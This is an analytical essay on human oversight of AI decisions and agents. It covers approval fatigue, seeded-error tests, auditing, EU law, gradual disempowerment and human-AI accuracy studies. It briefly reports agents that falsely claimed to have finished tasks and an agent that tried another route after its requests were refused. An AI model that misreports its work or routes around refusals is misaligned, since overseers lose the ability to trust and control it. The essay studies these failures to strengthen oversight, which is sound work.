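Counting steps instead of claims changes the figures an auditor would report. If the agent takes 40 steps per claim, 10,000 claims involve 400,000 steps. Suppose 500 claims go wrong, each because of a single wrong step. The error rate is then 5 percent of claims but only 0.125 percent of steps. If the caseworker stops 240 of these errors, her catch rate is 48 percent either way, but her override rate is 2.4 percent of claims or 0.06 percent of steps. If she had to approve every step, at ten seconds each, she would need about 1,100 hours, two-thirds of her working year, and would meet one error in every 800 requests. Reviewing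 only finished claims would take far less time, but by then the agent would already have sent its emails.

### Approval requests and routine consent

People who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions tend to stop paying close attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Some of the best evidence concerns Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Users approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, because most requests are probably harmless.

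Anthropic therefore ran, in effect, a seeded-error test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

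An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the catch rate in this experiment by about half a percentage point.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts its users less. The company does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment, so the check's false override rate is unknown. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

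Some requests give users little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A caseworker would have the same difficulty if she had to approve "run closure routine" without being told that this would stop a family's €600 a month.

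*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that routine approval of an agent's requests may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Managers can easily mistake it for trust. Refusing a request also doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the intended limit. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected that limit.

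Users can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

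The interruption rate does not show how many harmful actions users missed, so it can't establish which interpretation is right. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. In 32 percent of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test, so supervision may develop differently in other fields.

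Plans may be a better unit of review than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of its permission requests. Users clearly engage more with plans, but they may reject some because they prefer another approach, and the figures don't show whether they catch more errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms are adding plan review, warnings about irreversible actions and ways to redirect an agent mid-task.

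### Setting limits before the agent acts

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should do more of their oversight before an agent starts. They build on the anticipatory mode in Baum and Laux's taxonomy. The person responsible writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh when the rules leave a choice open, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter to a human. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

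Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal. Once she finds it in the records, she can write her commitment to students into the agenda.

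Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", an appearance of control that doesn't change what the agent does. Their method also takes a lot of the responsible person's time. The technology must be able to represent reasons with exceptions, keep records that a human can read, and apply revisions promptly. They doubt that current agents meet these conditions, and argue that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do. Their account covers only a single person supervising one or more agents, and would need further work before it could apply to a benefits office, where managers, lawyers and a supplier may all set limits.

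Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, start from the legal duties of providers, including the AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight. They conclude that when an irreversible action would create an unacceptable risk, reviewing it afterwards is not enough, and someone must be able to intervene before it takes effect. The software should hold that action and anything that depends on it while the agent continues with the rest of its work. In the benefits office, the agent could keep calculating other applicants' incomes while a closure letter waited for the caseworker.

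Nannini and colleagues distinguish permission, which blocks forbidden actions, from authority, which ensures that the right person makes an informed judgement about consequential ones. They want technical limits to sit outside the AI model. For example, an agent that only needs to read email should be technically unable to send it, because a written instruction not to send may fail. They also want records that link each proposed action to the risk assessment, the person notified, her decision and reasons, and the result.

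The hardest problem Nannini and colleagues identify is drift. An agent's behaviour may change as it accumulates memories or combines its tools in new ways. If a provider can't trace those changes, it can't show that the agent is still the system it assessed. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market. They wrote in April 2026, before the EU postponed the duties for recruitment, credit and benefits systems, so for those uses their conclusion applies only once the duties take effect. They also acknowledge that the AI Office had issued no specific guidance on agents, that the relevant standards were still drafts, and that no mature methods existed for evaluating drift in systems of several agents.

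### What an auditor could examine

An auditor can compare the office's written limits with what the software allows. In a test copy of the software, she could tell the agent to close a claim it is not allowed to close, refuse its request for approval, and see whether it gets the same result another way. She should also count the daily approval requests and check whether each one shows the effect on the applicant.

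The number of actions that need approval depends partly on how many are irreversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions in a sample from its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the office's agent would take 3,200 irreversible steps a year, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take the caseworker about 530 hours. But an AI model classified the actions, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. A benefits agent that writes to applicants all day would probably have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

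The auditor should judge reversibility from the applicant's position. The office can restart a payment in a minute, but it can't reverse an eviction caused by the missed payment.

Action logs are most useful when the auditor follows whole claims through them. She could take 60 closed claims, reconstruct every step, and look for patterns, such as closures that mostly affect people who have recently moved. The logs also need checking against outside records, which for the benefits agent would be payment and postal records. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents to find weaknesses, and some agents reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

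Seeded-error tests can still work if the error enters early in the process. The auditor could give the agent a copied case with an outdated address and see whether anyone notices before the claim closes. This would test the limits, requests and reviewers together.

### When an institution loses control of its system

A supplier can change how a firm's reviewers supervise an AI agent without asking the firm. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already set a different mode. In a small firm where no one had set a mode, developers went from approving commands to relying on an automated check. Anthropic did notify users and let them switch back, and its evidence suggests that the change made users safer.

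The benefits office could face a more serious version of this problem, which even a perfect catch rate would not reveal. Suppose its caseworker catches all 500 wrong recommendations. She has substantive control over individual claims, but the supplier still sets the threshold at which an income difference counts as suspicious. The office can't change that threshold or export its records to another system, and the staff who knew how to decide claims unaided have retired.

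Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a much broader argument about "gradual disempowerment". Governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less need to accommodate people, and people lose some of their means of influence. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others, for instance when companies use economic power to shape laws. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, even without a sudden jump in AI capability or an AI that openly rebels.

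If fifty caseworkers in the benefits office think a new rule is cruel, they can object, leak it to the press or refuse to apply it, and the office can't easily run without them. If an AI agent and two supervisors do the same work, the office depends far less on its staff's consent, even when both supervisors are conscientious.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that this scenario includes feedback that worsens the loss of control but none that slows it. He argues that people interpret new technology, organise against it and change its course, so he expects resistance, political conflict and differences between countries, any of which could interrupt or reverse the trend. The cases against Uber and the Austrian ban on the employment service's algorithm are examples of such resistance.

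Jedlička makes a good case against treating gradual disempowerment as the natural outcome of current trends. But he presents his historical comparisons as illustrations, not predictions, and resistance can fail or come too late. The Dutch fine against Uber came six years after the drivers' collective complaint. The disagreement is largely about whether people will notice that they are losing influence while they still have enough power to reverse the loss.

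Another objection is that officials can always order a change of course as long as their AI systems obey them. On this view, people would lose power only if the systems disobeyed or a few people seized control of them. This is persuasive when officials understand the system and can operate without it. It is less persuasive if switching the system off would stop payments to thousands of families, because the head of the office would have the authority to switch it off but no acceptable way to use that authority.

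### Indicators of institutional control

An audit can establish whether a particular office still has workable alternatives, but it can't settle what will happen to humanity's influence. The indicators below are a proposal based on these arguments, and organisations already use versions of some of them for other purposes.

| Question | Evidence to request | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the office know which systems it uses? | A list with the purpose, start date and person responsible for each | The Dutch data protection authority examined the tax administration's selection tools |
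| Who can change goals and thresholds? | The last change the office requested, who made it, and the time and cost | Financial auditors test who can change accounting software |
| Can staff decide unaided? | Results on copied cases, repeated each year | The Wisconsin court trial compared aided and unaided decisions; the EDPS recommends periodic tests |
| Has the office rehearsed a shutdown? | The date, length and resulting backlog | EU financial firms must test continuity plans, mainly for technical failures |
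| Can it leave its supplier? | Exported records, an exit plan and a trial of an alternative | EU financial firms must assess this dependence and plan exits for critical functions |

Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, regulators can demand evidence about suppliers and shutdowns. But a bank could pass a continuity test by switching to a backup copy of the same AI system, so an audit of human control would have to check whether people could do the work themselves.

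An office needs to measure how well its staff decide cases without the system more than once, because that skill may fade slowly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers may eventually lose the skills and knowledge they need, and that oversight can deteriorate before any specific failure reveals it. Suppose staff working without the system correctly decide 81 percent of 200 copied cases in one year and 70 percent of 200 similar cases two years later. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large, so the office would have good reason to schedule regular unaided work.

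A shutdown rehearsal can reveal a staff shortage that a skills test misses. About 45 claims reach the office each working day, and at 25 minutes per claim one caseworker can decide 18 of them unaided. After a five-day shutdown, the office would be about 137 claims behind. It could protect applicants during a rehearsal by bringing in extra staff and deciding urgent claims first. If it could not find those staff for a planned week, it would probably not find them in an emergency.

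To check an office's control over thresholds and suppliers, the auditor should ask for a recent example of a change as well as the contract. The contract may let the office change the income threshold, but if the last request took seven months and cost €50,000, caseworkers had to use the old threshold in the meantime.

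## Should people keep decisions that AI makes more accurately?

Seeded errors, skills tests and shutdown rehearsals take time and money, which is hard to justify if human control of the decisions doesn't benefit applicants. If an AI system is more accurate than its reviewer, her overrides can leave applicants worse off.

The caseworker's review cut the benefits office's wrong decisions from 500 to 320 a year. Suppose the provider then cuts the system's errors to 50 a year, while her catch rate of 48 percent and her false override rate stay the same. She would catch 24 errors but wrongly reject about 63 good recommendations, so the office would make 89 wrong decisions a year, compared with 50 without her. An auditor who looked only at her catch rate would see no change, because she is no worse at her job than before. In practice she would probably override less as errors became rarer, and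 her review would still be worthwhile if missed errors did much more harm than false overrides.

### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g expresses the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations.

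People working with AI did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). One team found both patterns using the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people with AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision, as the caseworker does.

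Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update the evidence to include generative AI. Across 420 papers, they find the same pattern, in which people working with AI do better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Joint results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

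### Doctors and diagnostic systems

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's initial complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 percent and the physicians 46.8 percent. Its tests would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

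In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticised an earlier version of the study because its 21 physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues. The published study let physicians use reference materials, and the gap was still very large.

The study has other limitations. The physicians and the system worked through simulated written exchanges, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* explains that the software could generate an answer when a patient's file did not contain one. The emergency cases included only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed the reference diagnoses for 71 emergency cases and corrected 13, so some of the unreviewed diagnoses may also be wrong. The study did not measure whether patients would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will interact with the system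 directly.

A study published in *Science* in April 2026 found a smaller gap using real emergency records. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out that the task was to give a blinded second opinion. The model did not make decisions in real time or manage patients.

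These results make it hard to defend medical review by arguing that doctors diagnose better. But the scores compare AI alone with doctors alone, so they don't show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's diagnosis. They also concern questions that usually have a correct answer. There is often no correct answer to whether a job applicant deserves an interview, and a hiring tool's "accuracy" may only mean that it predicts whatever outcome its designers chose. AI is also not always more accurate, and in the Wisconsin bail trial, the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

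### Policies that assume capable reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) treats poor human review as a reason to doubt the system rather than to remove the reviewer. He examined 41 policies and found that most research contradicts their assumption that people can oversee algorithms reliably. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. Green argues that judging the predictions is harder than making them.

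Green's second criticism is that a human reviewer makes a flawed system look acceptable. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing if they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it can't change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

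Reviewers can also take the blame for other people's choices. Green borrows Madeleine Elish's term for such an operator, a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator can absorb the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the people who built or bought it. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible.

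Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the careless use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because it presents a system in the best light without explaining what the human does. They think the metaphor also misleads people. In an engineer's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back to the machine, but in everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means informing them. A caseworker who gets a monthly list of refusals is in the loop in the everyday sense but has no control over the decisions.

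Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports the claim, and an auditor could sensibly ask the same questions. They do not measure how common humanwashing is. They also go too far when they infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A person working with an AI can make more errors than the AI alone and still make fewer as the AI improves. When the benefits system's errors drop from 500 to 50, the office's wrong decisions fall from 320 to 89, even though the caseworker now adds more errors than she removes.

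### Approval before adoption

Green would replace these policies with a two-stage procedure. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show through experiments that its staff can oversee the algorithm. Second, the agency would publish this justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval.

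Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be off limits however accurate the system became. For the rest, the balance between people and algorithms would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit | People only |
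| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with AI only where research shows a benefit |

Calculating a payment from verified income might belong in the bottom left cell, while deciding whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment would belong on the right.

The proposal's main strength is that it puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the system. However, voters or councillors may approve a system that mostly harms people with little political influence, which is the proposal's main weakness. Results from experiments run before adoption can also become outdated when workloads rise, so Green wants agencies to keep monitoring reviewers afterwards. Some of his own evidence favours human review. Staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors, which is a reason to test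 each arrangement before concluding that its reviewers are ineffective.

### Doubts among financial regulators

In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, questioned how much firms should rely on a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they suggested retaining overall accountability matters more. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic".

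The regulators still support human review. In a consultation report published in June, the FSB describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists six forms of oversight, including approving every decision, stepping in only when necessary, shutting a system down, and letting customers appeal. It gives health insurance claims, the kind of decision at issue in the Cigna lawsuit, as an example of decisions that may need individual approval. The FSB also suggests that firms investigate people who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged. Even if machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and the individuals in charge remain accountable.

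This approach gives senior managers a reason to find out whether review works, because they can't blame the reviewer if it fails. It does less for a customer who has been refused a loan, because a director's accountability won't help her unless she can also challenge the refusal.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

People can value human decisions without believing that humans make fewer mistakes. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and that relying on quantifiable data can change the decision itself. For example, if a legal decision depends on whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment, a system that only counts missed appointments cannot settle it, even if its count is perfect.

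An *individual hearing* lets a claimant mention something that no form asked about, such as a sick child, to someone who can take it into account. This is a strong reason for human involvement when a decision requires discretion. But a caseworker who spends ten minutes on a file without talking to the claimant has not given her a hearing, so this reason supports interviews much more than it supports having a caseworker sign off on the decision.

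*Accountability* requires someone to answer for the outcome, but that person does not have to be the reviewer. Elish's work suggests that it should often be whoever chose the system and set the workload. *Contestability* requires that people affected by a decision get reasons for it and can appeal to someone able to change it, but a machine could still make the first decision.

Of the reasons for people to keep these decisions, *authority over contested values* is the one that greater accuracy weakens least. Somebody has to decide how many wrongful payments the office should accept to avoid one wrongful refusal. An accuracy score can't settle this, because counting both errors equally already treats them as equally bad. But the choice belongs to legislators and the head of the office. If each caseworker made it file by file, similar claimants would be treated differently.

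The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that any of the usual justifications supports a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he thinks people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. In an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq argues for a right to be treated by a "well-calibrated instrument" and warns that individual appeals can add errors. For example, wealthy parents might get their children's low grades raised even though the grades were right.

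The same could happen at the benefits office. Suppose 300 people appeal and the office was wrong to refuse 60 of them. If the appeal officer reverses 45 of the 60 wrong refusals and 60 of the 240 correct ones, appeals correct 45 errors and create 60. Huq concludes that review should cover the system's overall performance as well as single cases. That seems right, but even a well-calibrated system will wrongly refuse some people, and improving it later won't give them the benefits they need now. The office should keep the appeals and check whether its reversals are correct. When an appeal reveals an error, the office should look for the same error in the files of people who did not appeal.

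### What each position implies for an audit

An audit should test an organisation's stated reason for involving people, because the organisation could use a strong case for one kind of human involvement to defend another.

| Reason for human involvement | What to examine | What would count against the office |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | The reviewer's results compared with those of the system alone | Her review does more harm than it prevents |
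| Hearing and contestability | Interviews and the appeal route | Nobody who hears the claimant can change the outcome |
| Accountability and contested values | The institution's written justification, thresholds and approvals | Nobody with the proper authority chose the trade-offs |
| Limits on what the state or a company may do | Whether the system should be in use at all | The use is unlawful, or no accountable body has approved it |

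In practice, auditors should start with the last row. Green warns that even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to challenge, and a favourable audit of the reviewers could do the same. An auditor has no mandate to decide whether predictive policing is just, but she can establish whether anyone with that mandate considered the question, what evidence they had, and whether the system has since changed.

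If the use is legitimate but the reviewer adds errors, the office can narrow her role instead of abolishing it. Suppose it refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 claims and asks her to review only those. She would have 33 minutes for each, enough to call many of the claimants before deciding. She could only turn refusals into payments, so a mistaken override would cost the office money but would not deprive a family of its benefits. She would no longer catch wrongful payments, so the office would have to find those through sample checks.
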